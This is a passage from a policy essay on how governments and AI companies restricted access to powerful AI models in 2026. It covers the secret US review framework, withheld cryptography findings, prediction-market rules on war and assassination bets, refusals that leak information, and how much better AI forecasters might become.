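Sacks also criticized the situation that month, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks called its performance "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He apparently meant that holding back American models helps Chinese competitors. If so, the administration's adviser was making much the same complaint about delay as OpenAI, although he had blamed Anthropic for creating the alarm.

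By then, outsiders had trouble telling even which models were restricted. Gold wrote on 14 July that the government had eventually lifted its export-control ban on Anthropic, but Quartz reported later that month that Fable 5 was still restricted.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the review framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. The order classified the tests, and the threshold is also secret, but the order did not classify the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes an official explaining that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

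Most of what the public knows about the Trump administration's AI framework comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open-weight models. Several officials take part in the review, so no single office is responsible for it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. It was unclear which trusted partners would get early access, or whether they could include foreign governments.

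Some of the reported terms are good. During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. The framework also limits employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework covers companies' private use of their own models, which most proposals for regulating access miss.

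Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and a larger group, including Meta and Nvidia, attended a White House meeting on 4 August. The official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the first three. Smaller and open-source developers still had reason to complain, because they had to guess what was in the framework, while a large company that had read it could plan its next release around it. The smaller companies also feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

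Suppose two companies offer a hospital equally good systems, but only one can say that the government has reviewed its model. The hospital's lawyers will probably choose that one, even if the review tested only hacking ability and found nothing relevant to hospitals. The other company may have had no way to ask for a review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

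Critics of the secrecy disagreed about what should replace it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and said it could not work if only technology companies knew its contents. Trahan wanted a civilian agency to oversee the most advanced AI in a way that people could see and question, and she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act to create such a system.

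Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested the document under freedom-of-information law. He argued that the agencies cannot claim executive privilege, which protects some of a president's confidential communications, and that final agency decisions are "textbook public records", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). In September a coalition of groups from the left and right also called for its publication. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had still not released it.

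### From September to December

The administration then turned to promises by the companies. On 29 September six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that commits each to internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

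In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the accord's signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January.

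Outside auditors would be a real improvement if they were independent and published their findings. But the Accord's controls deal with how companies supervise their models and don't cover how to choose who may use them.

The government's involvement behind the scenes seems to have grown. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He gives no names or dates for the models, so outsiders cannot check how many there were or whether the companies could have refused. If the report is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the White House's July statement that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

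VandeHei thinks the government's approach is sensible, and there is a strong case for using the NSA. He describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. A civilian agency without those people might follow a fair procedure and still miss a serious danger. The NSA could run the tests, and a body that can explain itself in public could then decide who gets access.

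### Criteria, reasons, appeal and outside review

A fair selection process needs criteria that applicants can read, reasons for each decision, a way to appeal, and some review by people who did not make the decision. The American process in 2026 did poorly on all four, though some failures were more serious than others.

The lack of published criteria is the easiest problem to fix. The government could say it prefers partners who run essential services, have a security team and can repair flaws quickly, without revealing anything about its hacking tests. Anthropic has been more open than the government in this respect, publishing the staff limits, experience and paperwork that its own cybersecurity programme requires.

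Officials gave only general reasons. "National security" may be a true explanation for the ban on Fable 5, but officials could have given the same explanation if they were punishing a company whose chief executive had annoyed the president. Some of Trump's allies openly blamed Anthropic and Amodei for the need for more scrutiny. That does not show the ban was a punishment, and the government's quick approval of Mythos 5 for some users counts against the idea. A written explanation, with technical details removed, would have made the question easier to settle.

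Appeals matter most for users who have no other influence. Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department, and it got one model back two weeks later. A small utility that loses access has no similar way to get it back, and the order itself gives it no right to sue. Even a short procedure would help, such as a right to ask a second official to reconsider within ten days.

Outside review was almost impossible because outsiders lacked the documents. A secret test needs review more than a public one, because only people with access to it can notice a mistake. University experts with security clearances, or congressional staff from both parties, could examine the threshold and a sample of decisions without publishing either.

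Connor Leahy of ControlAI had wanted the government to decide, citing the separation of powers. The government took over part of the decision, but one branch acted alone. Congress passed no law setting the terms, and some members complained that they could not see them.

### When the answer itself is secret

The cases so far concern tools, but in December Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government withheld an answer. On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

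The companies did not name the affected algorithms, explain their methods or give exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

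This is a good case for restricting an answer, because an attacker could use the details at once, while everyone else needs time to replace their encryption. The public also received the part of the answer it could use, which was the advice to move to new encryption standards. A bank can follow that advice without knowing what is wrong with the old mathematics. On 2 December the NSA had told operators of the most sensitive government systems to make the move immediately, and eight large technology companies supported the call.

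The bank still loses something by not knowing which algorithms are weak. If it has 40 systems to convert and can convert five a month, the work will take eight months, and it would like to start with the most exposed. Officials who know the weak algorithms can put their own systems in the right order, while the bank has to guess or rely on advice from someone who knows.

Early knowledge of the weaknesses was also worth money. VandeHei writes that the government and the companies had been discussing the research since the summer. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared when the warnings became public. This is a problem even if nobody traded on the secret. Anyone who keeps such a list of insiders should record when each person learned the answer, so that investigators can compare that date with that person's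 trades.

The government reportedly also wanted to restrict the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their work on cryptography, and VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every laboratory complied. AFP interprets the joint statement as a sign that the tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026).

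The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, opposed a slowdown. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes coordination with national security agencies and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, especially when people need time to repair their systems. But she distinguishes careful publication from slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many capable researchers have tried and failed to break it. If researchers stop trying, any weaknesses remain and users learn of them later.

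Goldwasser also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. The joint statement supports this, because two companies found weaknesses independently within months. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on which products people buy.

The best reply is that research can help an adversary even if nobody publishes it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. Suppose a rival would need two years to find a weakness alone but could steal the result within three months. Pausing the research would then give the defenders more time. If the rival would find the weakness alone in six months, a pause would mostly keep the defenders from learning about it. Goldwasser's position is stronger when rivals are close behind and when laboratories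 can protect their findings. The companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models.

Anthropic had handled another discovery differently a few days earlier. Its models had found a theoretical attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. In November the company privately shared draft papers with outside cryptographers as well as the government. More than 20 specialists formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. When Anthropic published the papers on 30 November, the group issued its own assessment that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards.

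That is the kind of outside review the government's model framework lacked. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) considers the group's statement the important part of the story. People did not have to take Anthropic's or the government's word for how serious the attack was.

Even so, a few weeks of secrecy caused a good deal of panic. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted the main paper's title as a hash, a string of characters meant to conceal the original text. By the next morning someone had worked out the title. The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed the panic on everyone who had kept the paper secret. thezvi replied that critics had wrongly assumed that because this paper was harmless in the short term, nothing more serious was happening.

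Both have a point. In hindsight, the lattice papers did not need to be kept secret, but Anthropic could not be sure of that until experts had checked them. A public notice might have calmed people in the meantime. It could have said that a named group was reviewing a result, knew of no practical attack so far and would report by a certain date.

### What would carry over to forecasting

The June order would not cover a model that forecasts extremely well but cannot hack, because the order's threshold is based on hacking ability. A government that wanted to restrict forecasting models would need a different test, which would be harder to design. Researchers can test whether a model can break into a browser, but the danger of a forecast depends much more on the question and on who receives the answer.

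But limits meant to prevent hacking also affect forecasting when one model does both. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose flagship, went first to about 20 unnamed organisations in a preview, and any fund or ministry among them could have used it to build a better forecaster. Officials who choose partners for security work may therefore unintentionally give them an advantage in markets or politics. The simplest safeguard is to limit early users to the purpose they received the model for, and to check their logs.

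The companies warned the public about the cryptographic weaknesses but kept the details secret. That approach would suit a forecast about a weak levee, but not a forecast that a bank will fail, because the warning itself can cause the failure.

The people who control access to political forecasts would need to be more independent than those who control access to hacking tools. A president can reward friends by deciding which companies may use a hacking model, but could also deny the best forecaster to the opposition in an election year. The people who choose the forecaster's users should therefore serve fixed terms and include the opposition's nominees, and the president should not be able to dismiss them at will.

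## Whether rules about which questions may be asked can work

A rule about questions would spare officials some of the decisions about which hospitals, banks and political parties get access, which caused trouble in 2026. Everyone could use the forecaster, but not to ask, for example, which substations are weakest. Lawmakers have tried similar rules for bets on future events and found it hard to define what a question is about.

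### Bets on war and assassination

An event contract is a bet that pays a fixed sum, often $1, if something happens. If traders will pay 30 cents for a $1 contract on a ceasefire by June, they think the chance is roughly 30%. Prediction markets are exchanges that list these contracts, so listing a new one is a way to ask traders a question.

Since 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, has had the power to bar some of these questions. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) quotes the law's list of subjects: unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and anything similar that the commission adds. To bar a contract on one of these subjects, the commission must also find that it is contrary to the public interest. The commission has used the power only twice,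 in 2012 and 2023, both times against bets on elections, which are not on the list. A federal court overturned the second decision in 2024.

In May 2024, a few months before that ruling, the commission proposed to ban whole categories of event contracts, including those on elections, awards and games, according to CoinDesk's *U.S. CFTC Proposes Ban on Political Event Contracts* (2024). The article reports that the then chairman, Rostin Behnam, did not want his agency to become "an election cop". The CFTC withdrew the plan in February 2026, and its new chairman, Michael Selig, called it a "frolic into merit regulation". In March, according to The National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer*, CFTC staff reminded exchanges that the commission could still bar contracts on assassination, war and terrorism.

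In June the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed classifying a contract by the event that decides whether it pays. Under this test, a contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but a contract on how much crude oil passes through the strait does not, even though a war would affect the amount.

This test is easy to apply, but it sorts questions by their wording more than by what the answers reveal. Suppose a war would certainly halve the oil traffic, and in peacetime the chance of that happening is 2%. If traders put the overall chance of halved traffic at 12%, anyone can work out that they put the chance of war at about 10%. Barring every contract that reveals something about war would be worse, though, because businesses use contracts on oil, wheat and shipping to protect themselves against the effects of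 war.

The commission anticipated vague wording. It would treat a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro is out of office by a certain date as involving assassination, because his killing would make the contract pay. An exchange could avoid this by listing the kinds of departure that count, such as electoral defeat or resignation. This approach works for an exchange, which writes each contract once and shows it to a regulator, but it would work badly for an AI forecaster, because a killing could settle almost any question about whether a living leader will still be in office next year.

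The proposal called contracts on terrorism, assassination and war "highly likely" to be against the public interest. Three worries were that officials would leak or trade on secrets, that people planning an attack would bet against it to make it look unlikely, and that someone would commit violence to win a bet. The commission counted as an argument against a ban the risk that traders would move to foreign markets it cannot supervise.

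An AI forecaster doesn't pay anyone when its forecast comes true, so it gives no one a financial reason to commit violence. But many AI forecasters use market prices as input, so a misleading bet could distort their answers too.

The commission approved the final rule on 4 December. According to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*, the rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register and confirms the commission's view that it cannot review election bets in this way. Much of the dispute is about sports betting, which several states want to regulate as gambling. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the commission now defines gaming as the game itself, not betting on it.

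Some senators want a flat ban instead of case-by-case decisions. On 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which bans prediction market contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations and the death of an individual. It was the first bill on prediction markets to pass either chamber, according to *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Its supporters argue that the commission's discretion is no longer enough. The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026) reports that the exchange Polymarket took down a market on a nuclear detonation because of criticism on social media.

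A statutory ban would stop a future commission from relaxing the rule on its own, but its wording may be narrower than the commission's in one respect. According to Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act, banning prediction-market wagers on war* (2026), the first of the bill's two categories covers contracts that "expressly" reference the listed subjects. Taken alone, that category would seem to miss the neutrally worded contract on Maduro that the commission's test would catch. The House has until 3 January to pass the bill.

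### Bets by people who already know

A law can also allow a question to be asked but bar insiders from profiting from the answer. In April federal prosecutors charged a special forces soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using advance knowledge of a US operation in Venezuela to bet about $33,000 on Polymarket and win more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is set for 7 December, according to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*. President Trump's teleprompter operator made over $100,000 betting on the president's speeches. He had to give up his winnings and pay a $65,000 fine, according to The New Republic's *Democrats Have a Plan to Ban Federal Officials From Prediction Markets*.

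Several bills would go beyond prosecuting individual cases. A House bill proposed in June would stop members of Congress from betting on policy and elections (Revell, *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets*, 2026). Later that month, a House committee voted for a partial ban (Roll Call, *House panel advances partial prediction market ban*, 2026).

On 30 November the Democratic representatives Jason Crow and Mike Levin introduced a broader bill. Truthout's *Democrats Seek to Ban Congress, President From Betting in Prediction Markets* explains that it would ban all prediction-market trading by the president, vice president, cabinet, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. It would also bar other senior officials from betting on government matters. The bill also covers bets made through a spouse, child or company.

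The penalties could include a fine of up to $50,000 per bet or the loss of the winnings. The maximum fine alone would leave someone who had won $400,000 on one bet $350,000 ahead, so the law would need to require the loss of the winnings every time.

With rules like these, no one has to decide which questions are dangerous. They could also forbid officials from trading on answers from a government forecaster. But they work only when there is a trade for investigators to find, so they wouldn't stop an official from using a forecast to arrest protest organisers.

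### The Policy Analysis Market

The best-known fight over forbidden questions began in 2003, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was preparing a prediction market on the Middle East called the Policy Analysis Market. Traders would have bet on the political stability, economic health and military activity of eight countries in each quarter. They could also have combined questions, for example by betting on how unrest in one country would change if American troops left another. DARPA hoped these combined bets would produce the conditional forecasts that policymakers need.

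On 28 July Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan publicly attacked the project. Its website had shown sample bets, including ones on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. Wyden called it a "federal betting parlor" on atrocities. The senators thought it wrong to let people profit from deaths and feared that terrorists could make money from their own attacks. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day.

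The economist Robin Hanson, who had helped design the project, replied that the critics had misunderstood it. It mainly concerned the stability of countries, and the notorious examples filled a small part of one sample screen. Traders could have won only tens of dollars, far too little to finance or reward an attack. Hanson later analysed the press coverage and found that better-informed articles tended to be more favourable.

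In *Designing Real Terrorism Futures* (2006), he also considered a market that really would forecast attacks, and discussed ways to hide its prices from the attackers. With Ryan Oprea and David Porter, he ran a laboratory market in which some traders had a reason to push prices the wrong way. Prices were about as accurate as they were without those traders, because the others expected the manipulation and adjusted for it.

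That result only partly resolves the worry about misleading bets. Other traders can correct a false price if they know something about the event, but the CFTC argues that the public mostly doesn't when the event is an attack. Hanson's answer about money is stronger, because a limit of tens of dollars removes nearly all the financial incentive.

The senators objected on moral grounds to people profiting from the bets. That objection has little force against an AI forecaster, which can estimate the chance of unrest in Jordan without anybody betting on it. The government also lost every useful question on the market when it was cancelled. A rule that judged each question separately could have removed the questions about assassinations and kept the forecasts of economic growth.

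### Predictions about a particular person

Betting laws do not stop people from asking an AI forecaster about events they may not bet on. The European Union's AI Act, however, bans some predictions outright. It prohibits selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling the person or on their personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

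A prediction of this kind can be unfair even when it seems accurate. Suppose 100 people in a city of 100,000 will commit a serious assault this year, and a system flags 90 of them but also 1% of everyone else. About 92% of the people it flags, 999 in all, would not have committed a serious assault.

The Act still lets police use AI to help assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if the assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. It also lets customs officers use AI to predict where smugglers will hide drugs. The CFTC made a similar distinction in its proposal, where it was more willing to allow bets on crime rates across an area than on particular crimes.

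The European rule depends on the evidence behind an answer as well as on the question. A regulator can check that evidence more easily in a police program with fixed inputs than in a forecaster that reads dozens of web pages and uses different evidence each time.

The Act lets police use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must first agree that each use is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results. These provisions have also applied since February 2025, but police can use live facial recognition for these purposes only in countries whose own laws allow it.

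This is a good model for a few very sensitive questions, because someone independent reads each request before the system answers it. It could not cover many more, since judges, like auditors, don't have time to read every question put to a public forecaster.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Even if a system refuses only the questions whose answers would reveal a secret, the refusal can reveal the secret too. Suppose a database holds three secret numbers. A user learns that the largest of the three is 5, then asks for the largest of the first two. If the answer is 5, the system can safely give it, because the third number could still be anything up to 5. If the answer is less than 5, it would show that the third number is 5, so the system refuses. But a user who knows the rule can work out from the refusal that the third number is 5.

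Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a remedy in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). The system decides whether to refuse a new question without using the true answer, based only on that question, the earlier questions and the answers it has already given. It refuses if any set of numbers consistent with those earlier answers would make the new answer revealing. The user could have predicted the refusal from what she already knew, so she learns nothing from it.

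The drawback is that the system refuses many harmless questions. In the example, it must always refuse to give the larger of the first two numbers. If each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the largest, the answer would be harmless two times out of three.

Some questions, however, can always be refused without withholding a safe answer. If the user knows the total of three salaries and asks for the total of the first two, the answer reveals the third, whatever the figures are.

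To hide which banks are in trouble, a forecasting company would have to refuse questions about every bank. Suppose 10 banks out of 1,000 are in trouble, and the company refuses questions about those 10 and a random tenth of the rest. It would then be refusing questions about 10 troubled banks and 99 sound ones, so a refusal would raise the chance that a bank is in trouble from 1% to about 9%. That increase would lead some depositors to withdraw their money.

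A system's silence can reveal information and cause harm, even when the system is trying to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker cannot tell which, so it makes a minor attack, and the defender scores 2. The example then adds an AI that knows the defender's strength and can publish proof of it. When the defender is strong, the AI publishes the proof, the attacker gives up and the defender scores 3. When the AI publishes nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and makes a major attack, and the defender scores −10. The defender's average score is therefore −3.5 with the AI, compared with 2 without it.

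She would do better if the AI could commit in advance to publishing nothing in either case. A government that publishes a list of safe levees has the same problem, because a saboteur can look for the levees missing from it.

Selective silence does work if it leaves the attacker with too little to act on. In another game that Mattsson and colleagues analyse, four situations are equally likely. The defender wins in two of them if she knows which one she is in, and the attacker wins in the other two if he knows. If the situation is always announced, each side wins half the time. If only the two that help the defender are announced, she wins three quarters of the time, because the attacker can infer from silence only that he is in one of the other two, not which one. The best policy of this kind can be extremely hard to compute, even in fairly simple security games.

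### How harmless answers add up

A screener who judges each question separately can also miss what the answers reveal together. If each yes-or-no answer halves a list of about a million items, twenty answers are enough to pick out one, yet a screener who sees only the twelfth question has no reason to block it.

Providers can judge a user's whole history instead, using the same query logs that auditors need. But a journalist who covers energy will ask about hundreds of power stations in a year and may reach a limit long before someone with a narrower, malicious interest. Providers also don't know what a user has already learned from other companies or a library.

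Another approach is to give less exact answers, so that each one adds less to what the user knows. A forecaster could round its probabilities to the nearest 10%, for example. This would hardly matter for an election, but an insurer would get 0% for both a 1% and a 4% chance of flooding, though the second risk is four times the first. Mattsson and colleagues also discuss deliberately imperfect advice, and they expect competition between AI companies to discourage it.

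### When attack and defence need the same answer

Some questions are hard to screen because attackers and defenders want the same information. A list of tactics that workplace bullies use helps both someone who expects to face those tactics and someone who wants to use them. Mattsson and colleagues proved that no AI, however capable, can always find advice that helps only the defender if both sides see the advice and certain other assumptions hold.

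For example, suppose a museum has a painting worth $3 million in one room and a painting worth $1 million in another. Each night a guard can watch one room, and a thief can enter one. The guard's best plan is to watch the more valuable painting with probability 3/4 each night. The average loss is then $750,000 a night whichever room the thief chooses. The thief's best plan is to try the more valuable painting with probability 1/4 each night.

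Anyone can calculate both plans when there are two rooms, but finding the guard's best plan from scratch can be much harder with thousands of rooms and guards. Once somebody has that plan, finding the thief's best plan usually only requires solving a set of linear equations, which is comparatively easy. An AI that publishes the guard's plan therefore gives the thief what he needs to calculate his own.

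The theorem concerns three properties that cannot all hold together.

- The AI always gives the defender enough information to find her best plan.
- In at least one game, the attacker does not get enough to find his.
- Both sides receive the same advice and can interpret it equally well.

The proof assumes that the two sides meet once and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. It leaves out a small class of unusual games. It also assumes that the AI has unlimited ability, and that the attacker can do every calculation the defender can and also solve the linear equations. The result is interesting only if finding a plan from scratch is harder than converting one plan into the other, which computer scientists widely believe but had not proved.

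These assumptions leave out important differences between attackers and defenders. A power company often knows far more about its own equipment than an attacker does, so the same advice may be much more useful to the company. The company can also repair a weakness before the next attack, which changes the system the attacker faces.

"Harm" also has a limited meaning here, which is that the attacker can find his best plan, whether or not the defender ends up worse off. The guard who follows her best plan loses no more than $750,000 a night on average, even if the thief has read it. Without advice, she might always watch the more valuable painting, and a thief who noticed would take the other, costing the museum $1 million. In that case, publishing the plan would have helped her. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that this model leaves unclear how to measure the trade-off.

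The theorem is most useful for showing what a provider would have to change. The provider could stop giving attackers and defenders the same advice, for example by vetting users, as AI companies already do for some of their strongest models. It could also encrypt the advice so that only the defender can read it, or ask follow-up questions that a real defender would find easier to answer. Attackers will try to imitate defenders if the advice is valuable enough, so these measures work best when the provider can verify what users tell it.

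Private advice can improve the defender's chances. In one game, two players search for a treasure hidden in one of two places. If both are told where it is, each still gets half of it on average. If only the defender is told, her share rises to three quarters. But in another game, the attacker knows the defender has a private adviser and changes his behaviour, which leaves her with a score of 2 instead of 3.

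Without checks on users, then, a rule about questions will sometimes refuse people who only want to protect themselves.

### Who checks a secret list?

Somebody has to decide which questions the system will refuse. The CFTC can publish its list of subjects because naming a subject such as assassination doesn't help anyone do harm. But a detailed list of forbidden questions about power grids or viruses would show an attacker which ideas experts take most seriously.

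A secret list can easily become too long or stay in force for too long. This has happened to some extent with patents in the United States, where a 1951 law lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national security. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists reported in 2010 that more than 5,000 of these orders were in force. He had also obtained a 1971 list of technologies that officials were supposed to review for possible secrecy. It included solar cells that turned more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, which many ordinary rooftop panels now do.

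The patent law has two features worth copying. An order lasts for a year unless the government renews it, and an inventor can appeal and claim compensation. Entries on a list of forbidden questions could likewise expire after a year unless an official justified them in writing. The public could read the broad categories and the reasons for them, while reviewers with security clearances checked the individual entries.

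The CFTC's June proposal offers a useful procedure for ordinary subjects. The commission's staff would have to send an exchange their concerns in writing by day 15 of a review, and the exchange could reply by day 30. If the commission issued no order by day 90, the contract could stay on the market. For a question about making a virus more contagious, the system should instead refuse until somebody has decided that the answer is safe.

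Reviewers would also need to see a sample of refused questions, because the list alone does not show how the software applies it. Suppose one question in a million is dangerous, and the software refuses every dangerous question but also one harmless question in a thousand. Out of 100 million questions, it would refuse 100 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about 99.9% of its refusals would be mistakes. That many mistakes might be acceptable to prevent an epidemic, but not to protect a minister from embarrassment. Reviewers therefore need the authority to remove entries from the list as well as read them.

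## How large the advantage is and how long a restriction can preserve it

Refusing dangerous questions and reserving a system for officials both work only while the system is clearly better than the alternatives available to everyone else. Otherwise, people who are refused an answer or denied access can quickly get equally good answers elsewhere.

AI forecasters are now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters. They can become much more accurate only if the best humans still miss much that is predictable.

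### How much of the future anyone can predict

Some events are impossible for any forecaster to predict. Weather forecasts, for example, become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Daniel Reeves argues in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a post in his newsletter AGI Friday, that most of what people want to predict is about as hard as next month's weather. He expects AI to become far better than people at most tasks, but only slightly better at forecasting.

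His evidence comes from *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared betting markets with very simple formulas on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. The football formula used only how often home teams win (58% of the time) and each team's record over its last 16 games. If the home team had won 12 of those and the visitors 8, the formula gave the home team a 70.5% chance. The Las Vegas market, where people bet more than $1 billion on football in 2008, predicted the final margin only 3% more accurately than the formula. For films' opening weekends, a market beat a formula based on the number of cinema screens and web searches by 6%.

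Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a poor place to look for large gains, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep results uncertain. He also thinks the 3% looks small only because of what it is compared with. A forecaster who knew only which team was at home had a typical error of 14.5 points. Adding the teams' records cut the error to 13.7, and the market cut it to 13.3, so the market's extra gain was half as large as the gain from the records.

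Goel and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection. They looked separately at mismatched games, in which a winning team met a losing one, and the markets' lead was still only about 2–4%.

Alexander's comparison with politics is more persuasive. In football, the market's Brier score was about 0.04 better than guessing 50% every time. On Metaculus, where most questions are about world affairs, the professional forecasters' score is 0.13 better than guessing 50%. The limit in sport therefore does not apply to world affairs. But human forecasters have already achieved that 0.13 gain, and some of it comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. It is therefore weak evidence of how much further forecasts could improve.

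Alexander estimates how much AI forecasting could still improve using a rough scale on which the best AI forecasters score 30, professional human forecasters 35 and perfect foresight 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple formulas, it will reach about 56, closing about a third of the gap between the professionals and perfect foresight. If it beats Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety says it beat earlier experts, it will reach about 65, closing nearly half of that gap. These are only analogies, and Alexander remains unsure, putting the odds at about 70–30 that AI will go far beyond top humans instead of levelling off near them.

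An older finding gives him some support. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues reported that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times. Anyone who had studied only ordinary forecasters might have thought 60 days was close to the limit. A similar gain from AI would give a health ministry extra months to prepare.

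Reeves and Alexander also disagree less about the distant future than they seem to, because Reeves is talking about the next couple of years and allows that a true superintelligence might be different. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch says on behalf of Good Judgment that nobody has yet given AI systems and its superforecasters the same questions at the same time, so the size of any advantage AI systems now have over the superforecasters is unknown.

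Even if Reeves is right, a small advantage can be worth a lot to someone who uses it often. Suppose a fund can bet $100 at even odds and its forecaster is right 52% of the time. It expects to make $4 per bet, so 10,000 independent bets should earn about $40,000, and an overall loss is very unlikely. A minister who must decide once whether to evacuate a town gets almost nothing from the same two percentage points. If the best system is only slightly better than its rivals, reserving it for government gives officials little benefit and excludes the users who would profit most from it.

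### What the trading profits show

The most striking evidence that AI can forecast better than people comes from the prediction market Kalshi. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million there in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. FutureSearch, which bets when its AI disagrees with the market, has had more modest results. It gained 6% from June to September on a portfolio that began at $100,000.

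Luck could explain some of this. Summer's money doubled nearly 16 times. If 65,536 people each staked $35 on a fair coin and kept betting everything, on average one would win 16 times in a row and finish with about $2.3 million. Millions of Americans use prediction markets, and reporters hear about the winners. But AI traders can spread their money over hundreds of markets a week, which reduces the role of luck, so Summer probably had some real skill.

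That skill may not have been foresight. Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the AIs making money on the exchange Polymarket mostly use methods other than forecasting. Some quote both a buying and a selling price and earn the difference. Others buy a bet cheaply in one place and sell it for more in another, or trade on news before anyone else reacts. He describes a hedge fund that tried to judge, within 300 seconds of a story breaking, such as a drone strike, whether it would unsettle the price of Bitcoin. A fund can profit from that by reading quickly, even if it is no better than anyone else at predicting the next month.

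The size of the market also limits what a good forecast can earn. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 30 cents, and an AI correctly puts the chance at 40%. If sellers offer 5,000 contracts at prices rising evenly from 30 to 40 cents, the AI can buy them all at an average of 35 cents and expect a profit of $250. The price is then 40 cents, so buying more would have no expected profit. When Alexander asked Summer whether Summer could multiply his money by the same factor again, Summer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy profits on Kalshi and other people now had similar systems.

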